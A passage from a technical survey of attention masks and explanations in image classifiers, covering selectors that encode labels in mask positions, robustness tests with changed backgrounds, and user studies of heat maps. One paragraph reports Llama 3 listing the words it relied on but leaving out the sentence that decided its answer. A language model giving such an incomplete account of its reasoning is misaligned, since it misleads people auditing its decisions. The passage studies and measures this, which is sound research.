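$$p(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \ne p(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Here $x_v = a$ means that region *v* has content *a*, and $E_v = 1$ means that the selector chose that region. For the dog, the left side is 100% and the right side is 75%.

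Training on random masks therefore rules out codes based on irrelevant pixels, but a selector can still determine the answer from one region and show another that points to the same answer. The size limit contributed to the failure here. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label, but a selector limited to one patch cannot reach that score, because it would have to show both the color and the animal. Requiring very small masks may make a selector more likely to encode the label in its choice of region.

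### Filling the gaps with random values

The method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, also called Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but makes it harder for the predictor to recognize which features are missing. It replaces each removed feature with a random value from that feature's own distribution instead of a fixed value such as 0. The mask is soft, so the predictor receives a mixture:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat x_j$$

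Here $x_j$ is the original value of feature *j*, $\hat x_j$ is the random value, and $m_j$ is the feature's weight, between 0 and 1. In the café example, the predictor now receives an ordinary temperature on warm days, so it can't use a missing value as a sign of warmth.

The table gives results for three artificial tasks with a switch feature.

| Method | Switch feature selected (median) | Relevant features found | Typical running time |
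|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97% to 99% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88% to 98% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83% to 90% | 79 minutes |

The method still selected the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. It was less precise on credit-card customer records, for which the researchers generated artificial labels so that they knew the correct features. In the three tasks with a switch, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

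The selector can leak the answer even with a hard mask and replacement values that fit the visible features. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this would be impossible because the predictor would receive data that look like the originals. But suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the top-left patch of a picture is light or dark equally often, whatever the species. The selector keeps the patch when its shade matches the bird, light for a waterbird or dark for a landbird, and otherwise replaces it with a random light or dark patch. The predictor still receives light and dark patches equally often, and none of them looks artificial. However, the shade now matches the bird in 75% of pictures, because the selector keeps the half that already match and random replacement makes half of the rest match.

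Photographs pose a more practical problem. The method draws each replacement value independently, and neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, so a replaced region would look like noise. A predictor could easily learn to recognize that region and use its position as a code for the answer. The experiments didn't include photographs, only images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The soft mask also lets a little of each removed region through.

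### Coherent parts and selectors without labels

Another defence is to restrict the shape of the mask. iFAM uses PDiscoFormer's losses, which penalize ragged or scattered parts and parts that don't move with the object. The second penalty discourages the code in the digit example, because the uncovered pixel wouldn't move with the digit. None of these losses penalizes the selector for each patch it keeps, so a tiny coded mask also offers less advantage in training.

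But coherent parts can also form a code. A selector could keep the head for waterbirds and the wing for landbirds, and both would be compact regions that move with the bird. If it can keep or leave out each of eight parts, it has 256 combinations, more than enough for the 200 species in CUB. The chest X-rays suggest that coarser regions alone are not enough to prevent such codes. Losses of this kind rule out the simplest codes and probably make the others harder to learn, but they don't guarantee that the selector won't learn one.

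Preventing the selector from learning the task at all might be safer. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the selector could work like someone who summarizes a text without knowing which question the reader will ask. They considered this hard to achieve and wrote in 2020 that no existing model did it. FRESH trains the two networks separately, but its selector can still learn the task because it has access to the labels.

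For images, a segmentation network trained only to outline birds comes close to choosing regions without giving away the species. Its training never rewards it for helping the predictor, so it isn't pushed to encode the species in its masks. But it needs hand-drawn outlines, and it can't learn that the bill matters more than the wing. Its masks may still reveal the label by accident, for example if one species has a distinctive silhouette or if the network outlines birds less accurately on water.

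### How to detect label encoding

An auditor can begin with Jacovi and Goldberg's test, which is to train a classifier on the masks alone. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, the masks probably don't encode the label by position in any simple way. High accuracy is a warning but not proof that the model is using such a code, because some tasks make the label obvious from any good mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right.

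Applying the mask from one picture to another can show whether the predictor uses the mask as a code for the answer. If the mask from a 6 makes the predictor answer "6" for a picture of a 3, the predictor is responding to the mask rather than the visible pixels.

Neither test would detect the problem with REAL-X in the cat and dog task, because the mask reveals only the color, which by itself has no relation to the label, and the predictor does respond to the animal. The auditor would have to change the color, run the selector again and check whether it now shows the other animal. If it does, that is a sign that the explanation leaves out something the classifier relied on.

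Puli and colleagues developed the STRIPE-X score for this problem. It starts from the EVAL-X score, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a network trained on random masks gives to the correct label. It then subtracts 20 times an estimate of how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond what the visible content reveals. The table shows their results on the cat and dog pictures, where higher scores are better.

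| What the selector shows | Encodes the label? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal that determines the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that determines the label | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

A classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50% would score −0.69. In theory, a selection that does not encode the label never scores below this on STRIPE-X, so a lower score is evidence of encoding. EVAL-X alone ranks the third selection above the second, although the second does not encode the label. ROAR, a test that removes the selected regions and trains a new classifier on the rest, gave the first and third selections the same score.

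The auditor does not need to know how the explanation was produced. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and list every word it relied on. Each review contained two adjectives, and its second sentence determined which one described the film. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but not the second sentence. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

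The score depends on several trained networks, and errors in any of them can give a good score to a selection that encodes the label or a bad score to one that doesn't. An auditor should therefore first test the score on the same pictures with two selectors, one built to encode the label and one that always shows the same region, and check that their scores differ.

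## Whether focusing improves accuracy

With L2X, the classifier was 96% accurate even though the one-pixel masks were useless as explanations, so high accuracy is not evidence of good focus. Supporters of built-in attention claim the converse, that focusing on the right region makes a classifier more accurate.

Whether focusing improves accuracy depends on the test images. If they resemble the training data, the background usually fits the label, so ignoring it could lower accuracy. Ignoring it should help when the backgrounds no longer match the labels as they did in training. Some methods also learn from regions that people have marked. Other networks lack this information, so the gains from these methods should be compared separately.

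### Familiar images

In 2018, Fukui and colleagues reported that their attention branch lowered ResNet-152's error on ImageNet from 22.19% to 21.37%, and ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 from 24.14% to 22.82%. The default form of their network had a lower error than the plain one at all five depths they tried on CIFAR-100, by 0.31 to 2.22 percentage points, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

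It is less clear that attention caused the gain. The branch adds convolutional layers, and extra layers alone can produce a gain of this size. Going from a plain ResNet-56 to a plain ResNet-110 lowered the error by 1.47 points. The branch's second loss may also account for part of the gain. A simple control would keep the branch and its loss but fix the attention map *M* at 0. The factor 1+*M* would then be 1 everywhere, so any remaining gain could not come from focusing. Fukui and colleagues report neither this control nor a plain network with the same number of weights.

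Two of their other results are also reasons for caution. SENet, an earlier design that weights channels instead of locations, lowered ResNet-152's error to 21.90% by one of their figures and 21.57% by another. Most of the benefit of adding a weighting module may therefore not come from selecting regions. Their largest gain was on photographs of cars, where ResNet-101's accuracy at naming the car's model rose from 90.2% to 97.1%. But the plain network named the maker correctly only 90.1% of the time, which should be easier because the model determines the maker. The plain networks may not have been trained well, which would exaggerate the gain.

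*Inhibited Self-Attention* offers a cleaner comparison because it changes the attention weights without adding layers or losses. Its attention maps fell on the object much more often, but average ImageNet accuracy over three runs rose only from 78.9% to 79.0%. The Differential Transformer, a competing design, scored 79.1% with less attention on the object.

AIM, which masks feature maps at several depths, improved accuracy slightly. Alshami and colleagues (2025) added it to ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern convolutional network, and accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 89.2% to between 90.1% and 90.7%, depending on the settings. On CUB the gain was 2 to 3 points. It was about the same when they moved the birds to the edge of the picture (77.0% without AIM and 79.3% with it), so the masks don't work merely by favoring the center, where photographers usually put the subject. AIM also adds a second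 pathway and a classification loss at each stage, so, as with the attention branch, it's unclear whether the masking caused the gains.

INTR was usually less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Paul and colleagues compared the two on eight collections of pictures.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | INTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 98.5% | 97.4% | −1.1 |
| CUB birds | 83.8% | 71.8% | −12.0 |
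| Butterflies | 95.6% | 95.0% | −0.6 |
| Fish | 71.9% | 81.1% | +9.2 |
| Dogs | 77.1% | 72.5% | −4.6 |
| Pets | 89.5% | 90.4% | +0.9 |
| Cars | 89.3% | 86.8% | −2.5 |
| Aircraft | 80.9% | 76.1% | −4.8 |

Paul and colleagues stress that they designed INTR to be interpretable, not to be more accurate. But its results don't fit well with the idea that attention helps by filtering out clutter. INTR almost matched ResNet-50 on Birds-525, where many pictures are cropped to the bird, but did far worse on CUB, where the birds are often small and the backgrounds complex. Paul and colleagues suggest that INTR has trouble with such pictures. The comparison should if anything have favored INTR, because its feature extractor had also been trained on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with boxes around the objects.

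### Tests with changed backgrounds

Researchers have built several tests in which the background no longer helps.

| Test | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% of birds on the matching background | Each kind of bird equally often on land and water |
| TravelingBirds | Background goes with the species | Background no longer goes with the species |
| Waterbird200 | CUB's ordinary photographs of 200 species | The same birds on misleading backgrounds |
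| MetaShift | Cats mostly indoors, dogs mostly outdoors | Cats and dogs indoors |
| ImageNet-9 | ImageNet | Objects on a background typical of their class, or on a random one |

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and MetaShift, and the gap between accuracy on typical and random backgrounds for ImageNet-9. Both sets of ImageNet-9 images are composites, so any harm from cutting and pasting should affect them about equally and mostly cancel out of the gap.

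Gains are much larger on these tests than on familiar images. *Inhibited Self-Attention* raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 2 points, and AIM raised it by up to 11. The next table compares two versions of AIM with plain ConvNeXt-tiny, including on a harder form of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on the matching background. "Share on bird" is the share of a heat map's total weight that falls on the bird.

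| | Plain network | AIM, three stages, target size 35% | AIM, two stages, target size 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 81.6% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Share on bird | 68.3% | 63.0% | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds without exceptions, worst group | 39.6% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| Share on bird | 57.2% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| TravelingBirds, accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% | 77.4% |
| Share on bird | 74.4% | 72.6% | 85.0% |

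The gains in accuracy are large compared with the variation between runs, but they don't correspond to how much of the heat map falls on the bird. With the 35% target, accuracy rose by 9 to 37 points, while the share of the map on the bird stayed the same or fell. Either the heat maps are a poor measure of what these networks relied on, or much of the improvement has a cause other than better focus. Alshami and colleagues think accuracy improved because the network made more use of genuine features, an explanation that fits the two-stage version better than the three-stage one.

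In the harder form of Waterbirds, every training bird is on the matching background, so the labels give no reason to prefer the bird to the background. The network's preference for the bird must come from elsewhere, perhaps from its earlier training on ImageNet or from the penalty on large masks, since a bird usually fills less of the picture than its surroundings. That penalty could be harmful in tasks where the objects are large and the spurious cues, such as watermarks, are small.

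### How much early masking adds

Some of the best evidence on changed backgrounds comes from iFAM, because Aniraj and colleagues built it on DINOv2 and compared it with other classifiers that use the same pre-trained transformer. The following models were all trained on CUB's ordinary photographs. Training changed only the final classifier in the "frozen" models and the whole transformer in the "fine-tuned" ones.

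| Model | CUB | Waterbird200 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 68.4% | 23.2 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 89.2% | 76.6% | 12.6 |
| PDiscoFormer, 4 parts | 89.1% | 76.0% | 13.1 |
| iFAM, 4 parts | 90.1% | 86.1% | 4.0 |
| Early mask from a supervised segmentation network | 91.4% | 88.8% | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's accuracy on CUB by 2.4 points and lowered it on Waterbird200 by 8.2 points. The fine-tuned network had probably learned to use the backgrounds in CUB, so part of its gain there came from a cue that caused errors on Waterbird200. It had the highest CUB accuracy in the table but was the least robust model.

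PDiscoFormer was no more robust than frozen DINOv2, although it finds the bird's parts and weights its features by them. Its soft, late masks made the decision easier to inspect but apparently did not exclude the background. iFAM finds parts in the same way but masks early, and it came within 3 points of the classifier whose segmentation network was trained on hand-drawn outlines.

The results on other tests were similar. On MetaShift, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 75.5% for PDiscoFormer. On ImageNet-9, iFAM scored 93.5% on typical backgrounds and 91.1% on random ones, a gap of 2.4 points, while DINOv2 scored 93.1% and 87.1%, a gap of 6.0 points. On the unaltered pictures, iFAM was slightly less accurate than DINOv2, at 97.5% compared with 98.1%.

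A strong pre-trained network also accounts for some of the high scores. On MetaShift and Waterbirds, fine-tuning DINOv2 without a mask beat every earlier method designed to resist misleading backgrounds. Most of those methods used ResNet-50, so some of iFAM's advantage over them comes from DINOv2, not the mask. But this pre-training didn't help on ImageNet-9, where DINOv2 had a larger gap than several networks trained only on ImageNet.

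### Which component produces the gain

Aniraj and colleagues removed or changed one component of iFAM at a time, starting from the version with four parts.

| Version | CUB | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| No second stage | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
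| No classification loss in the first stage | 88.9% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Second transformer frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Removing the second stage lowered accuracy the most, by 10.1 points on Waterbird200 and 13.1 on MetaShift. The drop is unlikely to be due to the smaller model size, even though this change removes an entire transformer as well as the early mask. In the last row, where the second transformer stayed frozen, iFAM still scored 83.7% on Waterbird200, about 7 points more than frozen DINOv2 without a mask. Most of the benefit therefore came from hiding the background, and training the second transformer added a little over 2 points.

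Soft masks slightly lowered accuracy on Waterbird200, but the drop is too small to establish a difference without repeated runs. They lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MetaShift and raised it slightly on CUB, as one would expect if the masks let through a little useful background.

The version without part-shaping losses is the hardest to interpret. Aniraj and colleagues consider its low scores direct evidence that these losses distinguish iFAM from earlier selectors. This is plausible because a selector trained only on the classification loss isn't penalized for keeping a lake that helps predict the label, and it can also encode the label in its choice of patches. But this version also merges the four parts into one, which could also lower its scores. Going from 4 parts to 16 made almost no difference on Waterbird200 (86.1% and 86.2%), which suggests that the number of parts matters little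 there. The comparison lacks the experiment that would settle the question, a version with one part and the shaping losses that still apply.

On MetaShift, iFAM's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% with four parts to 78.8% with eight, because one of the additional parts focused on indoor objects. Removing that part after training raised accuracy to 81.7%, and also dropping patches that fit their assigned part poorly raised it to about 83%. These corrections are useful for a model that is already deployed, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by using eight parts instead of four.

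The procedure for finding the harmful part needs at least some validation pictures of cats outdoors or dogs indoors. If cats are indoors and dogs outdoors in the validation pictures too, dropping the indoor part will probably lower accuracy, so the procedure will keep it. A person can find the harmful part without such exceptions by looking at the part maps and noticing that one keeps landing on the furniture, but they have to know that furniture is irrelevant.

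The extra robustness takes about 30% more computation than a single transformer if the second pass skips the removed patches, and roughly twice as much as a single transformer if it doesn't. Without skipping, iFAM classified 151 pictures per second on one graphics card at a width of 224 pixels, and 43 per second at 518 pixels, the width used for birds. Skipping saves less when the computer processes several pictures together, because it has to pad every picture in the batch to match the one with the most selected patches, so one close-up of a bird can slow down the whole batch.

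### Training with regions that people supply

If someone has marked the relevant region in each training picture, the training loss can penalize attention anywhere else. The general form is

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} (1 - M_{ij})\,H_{ij}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, $H_{ij}$ is the attention that the network's map gives to each location, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The map can be built into the network or computed post hoc at every training step. The network uses the marked regions only during training.

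This approach takes its slogan from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which trained models by constraining their explanations. Later researchers guided attention with boxes, outlines and records of where people looked. Such annotations are expensive, although Alshami and colleagues cite evidence that marking a small fraction of the pictures can be enough. In 2022, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues took the regions from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, so nobody had to draw them.

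Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, object to both parts of that method. They inspected CLIP's regions for pets and flowers and found that many were fragmentary or in the wrong place. They also argue that a penalty on outside attention is incomplete, because it gives the network no reason to attend to the object. CAMAL therefore uses segmentation masks, which outline the object exactly, and replaces the penalty with a difference between two averages:

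$$L = L_{class} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

Grad-CAM computes the attention in each picture for the correct class. α is the average attention inside the outline, and β is the average outside it. Training averages the difference between them over each batch. In the invented example below, a picture has ten locations, four of which show a bird, and training favors the map with the lowest penalty.

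| Attention map | α | β | Penalty on outside attention only (β) | CAMAL's penalty (β − α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on the whole bird, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 on the bill, 0 on the rest of the bird, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler penalty is lowest for the empty map and equal for the first two, while CAMAL's is clearly lowest for the map that covers the whole bird. But if only the bill separates two species, the second map may describe a good decision more accurately. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement over whether a classifier should use the whole object or only its most telling part. They choose the whole object because they consider decisions based on it more reliable.

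Computing Grad-CAM separately for each training picture would be slow, so CAMAL adds up the correct-class scores of all the pictures in a batch and computes the gradient of the sum. One picture's score doesn't depend on another picture's features, so each picture's gradient is the same as if it were computed alone. Training needs one extra backward pass per batch instead of one per picture. This increased training time by at most 5% for ResNet-18 and by 30% to 73% for the five other networks, but it doesn't affect prediction time.

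Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, and photographs of 102 kinds of flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with a version guided by CLIP's regions. The table shows their results averaged over the six networks. "Overlap" is the overlap score between the attention map and the object's outline.

| | Ordinary training | CLIP's regions | CAMAL |
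|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, accuracy | 80.0% | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Ultrasound, overlap | 7.6% | 2.5% | 38.0% |
| Pets, accuracy | 83.3% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Pets, overlap | 7.9% | 4.0% | 72.8% |
| Flowers, accuracy | 93.6% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Flowers, overlap | 5.6% | 9.8% | 73.0% |

CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The largest gains, about 12 points each, were on the ultrasound scans with ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the two networks that were least accurate on those scans under ordinary training. For MaxViT, which had the highest accuracy on all three datasets under ordinary training, the changes were +0.6, +0.1 and −0.4 points. Supplied regions seem to help most when a network would otherwise learn the task poorly.

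Correct regions seem to account for only part of the gain. In the CLIP column, average accuracy rose on the scans and the pets even though guidance from CLIP moved the maps further from the object's outline. The CLIP figures come from separate training runs, but CAMAL's own averages differed by no more than 0.3 points between the two sets of runs, so the comparison is reasonable. A penalty on attention may help partly by keeping the network from memorizing its training pictures, as other restrictions do, whatever region the penalty favors. Shu's random-mask control is consistent with this, since an uninformative mask produced part of the improvement in insertion scores. A similar control for CAMAL would train with outlines from the wrong pictures.

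The low overlap scores under ordinary training don't prove that the networks relied on the background, because a map that covers a tenth of a flower and nothing else has an overlap of only 10%. CAMAL's loss rewards spreading attention over the whole object, and its high scores show that the networks learned to do this in new pictures too.

Hundal and colleagues measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests. They emphasize an improvement of more than 35% over the CLIP-guided version, which had learned its maps from poor regions. Compared with ordinary training, the deletion score improved by 13.6% and the insertion score by 6.4%. Both comparisons are between different networks, so the risk described earlier applies.

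The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the experiments don't show whether CAMAL protects a classifier against changed backgrounds. Its design doesn't guarantee this, because Grad-CAM shows attention over a late feature map. A network could lower its penalty by moving information about a lake behind a bird to the bird's location in that map, instead of ignoring the lake.

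The evidence is stronger for masking the input with supplied regions, which reached 88.8% on Waterbird200. Chest X-rays provide a second example. Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM on SIIM-ACR, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the patients already have a chest tube as treatment, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. The score is how often the classifier ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. In the worst group, PDiscoFormer and iFAM, which find their own masks, scored 48.1% and 65.9%. Models that used people's annotations scored higher, with 72.0% for one that used hand-drawn boxes and 82.0% for Seg-ERM, whose training included segmentation masks.

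### When the background is evidence

The background can also help identify an object. Suppose a blurry bird looks twice as likely to be a waterbird as a landbird, and water appears behind 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds. From the bird alone, the probability of "waterbird" is 67%. Including the water raises the odds from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. A classifier that excludes the water loses this information. But where the two percentages are reversed, the correct probability is 33%, and a classifier that learned the old pattern will still give 89%.

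Some objects are hard to recognize without their surroundings. HardImageNet, a collection of ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, includes the space bar of a keyboard. On its own, a space bar is a plain strip of plastic, and it is debatable whether the surrounding keys are a spurious cue or part of what makes it a space bar. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, plain ConvNeXt-tiny classified 96.2% of these pictures correctly with only 36.6% of its heat map on the object. The most accurate version of AIM scored 97.3% with even less of its heat map there, 33.2%. For such classes, a score that counts all attention to the surroundings as a mistake is a poor measure of a classifier's quality.

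iFAM's designers had to change an assumption about context for the X-rays. One of PDiscoFormer's losses expects the background to lie near the edges of the picture, and a collapsed lung can appear there too, so they switched that loss off.

The bird results suggest that whether masking improves accuracy depends on how many pictures have misleading backgrounds. iFAM was 1.5 points less accurate than fine-tuned DINOv2 on CUB and 17.7 points more accurate on Waterbird200. If a user's pictures were a mixture of the two kinds, iFAM would make fewer mistakes overall once more than about 8% of them had misleading backgrounds. Below that share, fine-tuned DINOv2 would make fewer, but they would be concentrated in the pictures with misleading backgrounds. The threshold applies only to these two models and these birds, and Waterbird200's backgrounds are deliberately hard.

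Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to maximize. In the X-ray test, Aniraj and colleagues removed a part that covered the middle of the chest, where tubes are common and collapsed lungs rarely show. The worst group's score rose from 65.9% to 67.3%, while the overall score fell from 92.1% to 90.6%. But a chest tube is evidence that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung, so it can't help anyone find one in an untreated patient.

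## Whether people understand the classifier better

A doctor who knows that an X-ray classifier relies on chest tubes can disregard its answer for untreated patients. Designers hope attention maps will give people this kind of knowledge, and researchers have used four kinds of measure to test whether the maps do.

| Measure | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Preference | Choose the better of two maps |
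| Prediction | Say which label the classifier will give a new picture |
| Error detection | Say whether the classifier's label is right |
| Decision | Label the picture themselves, with the classifier's help |

Suppose a classifier calls every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. For a picture of a duck on a lake, one map highlights the lake, which the classifier relied on, and another highlights the duck. Most people would probably prefer the second map. But someone who saw the first could correctly predict that the classifier will call the same duck a landbird when it stands on grass. To notice that this label is wrong, they would also have to recognize a duck. A birdwatcher who recognizes ducks may not label pictures any better with the classifier's help.

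### Which map people prefer

Alshami and colleagues ran an online study of AIM, their network with masked feature maps. Each of 107 participants saw 25 of 100 pictures from the harder form of Waterbirds. Each picture came with two heat maps, one from plain ConvNeXt and one from the version with AIM, and participants chose the map that focused better on the main object. They chose AIM's map in 70.7% of 2,675 judgments.

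Both heat maps came from Grad-CAM, and participants never saw the masks that AIM uses to make its predictions. The study suggests that AIM changes the network in a way that people can see in a post-hoc map, but it doesn't test the built-in masks. Participants were also asked only about whether the map fell on the object, which the share of the heat map on the bird already measures.

Alshami and colleagues report that a result this clear would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. But their test treats the 2,675 judgments as independent, although each participant made 25 of them and about 27 people judged each picture. The preference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they report.

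Baumhauer and colleagues compared a built-in map, from bounded logit attention, with a post-hoc one, from Grad-CAM. They told 62 volunteers that two systems had given a picture the same label, such as the dog breed briard, and showed them the parts of the picture on which each system supposedly based its decision. Asked which system behaved more reasonably, the volunteers chose bounded logit attention 71% of the time and Grad-CAM 14% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases.

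This question rested on the assumption that both maps were accurate, so the volunteers would probably not have chosen a map that faithfully showed a network relying on the background. In another comparison, they chose the real attention map 79% of the time and a map taken from a different picture only 6% of the time. People can evidently tell whether a map fits a picture, but this comparison tested only whether the maps were plausible.

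Expert ratings have the same limitation. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the score can't show whether the maps would help anyone notice a mistake.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps and excluded ratings of trust and preference. Earlier research had found that people often rate explanations highly without performing better, and that the ranking of two methods can reverse when researchers measure performance instead of opinion.

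### Predicting the classifier's answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. Each of the three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new ones.

Six of the groups also saw a heat map with each picture they studied, and each of these groups saw maps from a different post-hoc method. One group saw no maps. The remaining group saw uninformative maps, which marked the parts of each picture that stand out to the eye, independently of the classifier. This group was included to test whether any heat map would help, for example by making people study the pictures more carefully.

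Nobody saw a map while predicting. If they had, they could have predicted correctly from a map that only encoded the label, like L2X's one-pixel masks, without learning anything about the classifier.

The three tasks differed in what people had to learn:

- The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the labels that participants saw were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
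- The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they had to learn subtler features such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of its labels were again wrong, and the aim was to understand its mistakes.

The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier's label, averaged over the three rounds.

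| What participants saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

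Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, where people only had to notice that the map kept highlighting the background. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains there. On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant gains. No method helped significantly with the foxes, where Grad-CAM scored lowest.

Participants shown the uninformative map did worse than those shown no map on two of the three tasks, by 3.0 and 3.8 percentage points, and slightly better on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and the groups in the fox task did not differ significantly. The control is better evidence that the gains on the first two tasks probably came from what the real maps showed about the classifier, since a meaningless map gave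 little or no benefit.

Colin and colleagues suspect that maps failed on the foxes because a map can show that the classifier looked at the ears, for example, but not which feature of the ears mattered. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. The network's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that people can learn from 15 pictures.

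Better deletion scores did not make a method more useful either. On the first two tasks, some of the methods with the best scores helped people least. A map therefore has to be both faithful and in a form people can learn from. Fel (2024) similarly concludes in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps are sufficient for finding biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones.

All six methods in these experiments were post-hoc. The same procedure would work for a built-in attention map.

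### Noticing mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared built-in and post-hoc explanations on the same tasks, with 950 participants across 19 separate studies. It tested Grad-CAM, the prototype models ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and BagNet, which has a built-in heat map because it adds up evidence from small patches.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the labels to make people rely on the explanations. For the two heat map methods, participants also said which of the four labels they thought the classifier had chosen. The results below are for bird pictures.

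| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Found the correct label when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Found the correct label when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Found the classifier's label when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

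With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Grad-CAM's maps gave people some idea of which label the classifier had chosen, but not of whether that label was wrong. When the classifier was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time but found the correct label about as often as they would have by guessing.

BagNet's results suggest that an exact built-in map is not enough to help people understand a classifier. BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. Even when the classifier was right, they succeeded only 50.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. Showing each map's total as a number might help people more than making the map more faithful.

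These results don't show that post-hoc maps are better than built-in ones, because Grad-CAM and BagNet explained different networks, and either the map or the network could have caused the difference. On birds, people accepted fewer wrong predictions with BagNet than with Grad-CAM, but on ImageNet they accepted more (64.4% with BagNet, 55.2% with Grad-CAM). Each study had only 50 participants, whose scores varied widely, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

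For the prototype models, participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) and no significant relation to ProtoPNet's. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' argument that "this looks like that" may be true for the network but not for the user.

Later researchers have criticized how HIVE presents these models. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE groups the prototypes by class and hides the similarity values, although the models compare a picture with all the prototypes and use those values to decide. This suggests that HIVE underestimates prototype models. The paper also considers fine-grained ratings of vague concepts unreliable. Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplifies complicated explanations, which makes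 them seem easier to use than they are. For example, HIVE showed participants ProtoTree's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. This objection suggests that HIVE overestimates the models.

Participants valued explanations even though the explanations did little to help them notice mistakes. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would use it for a low-risk task such as naming birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one such as self-driving cars.

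### Deciding with the classifier's help

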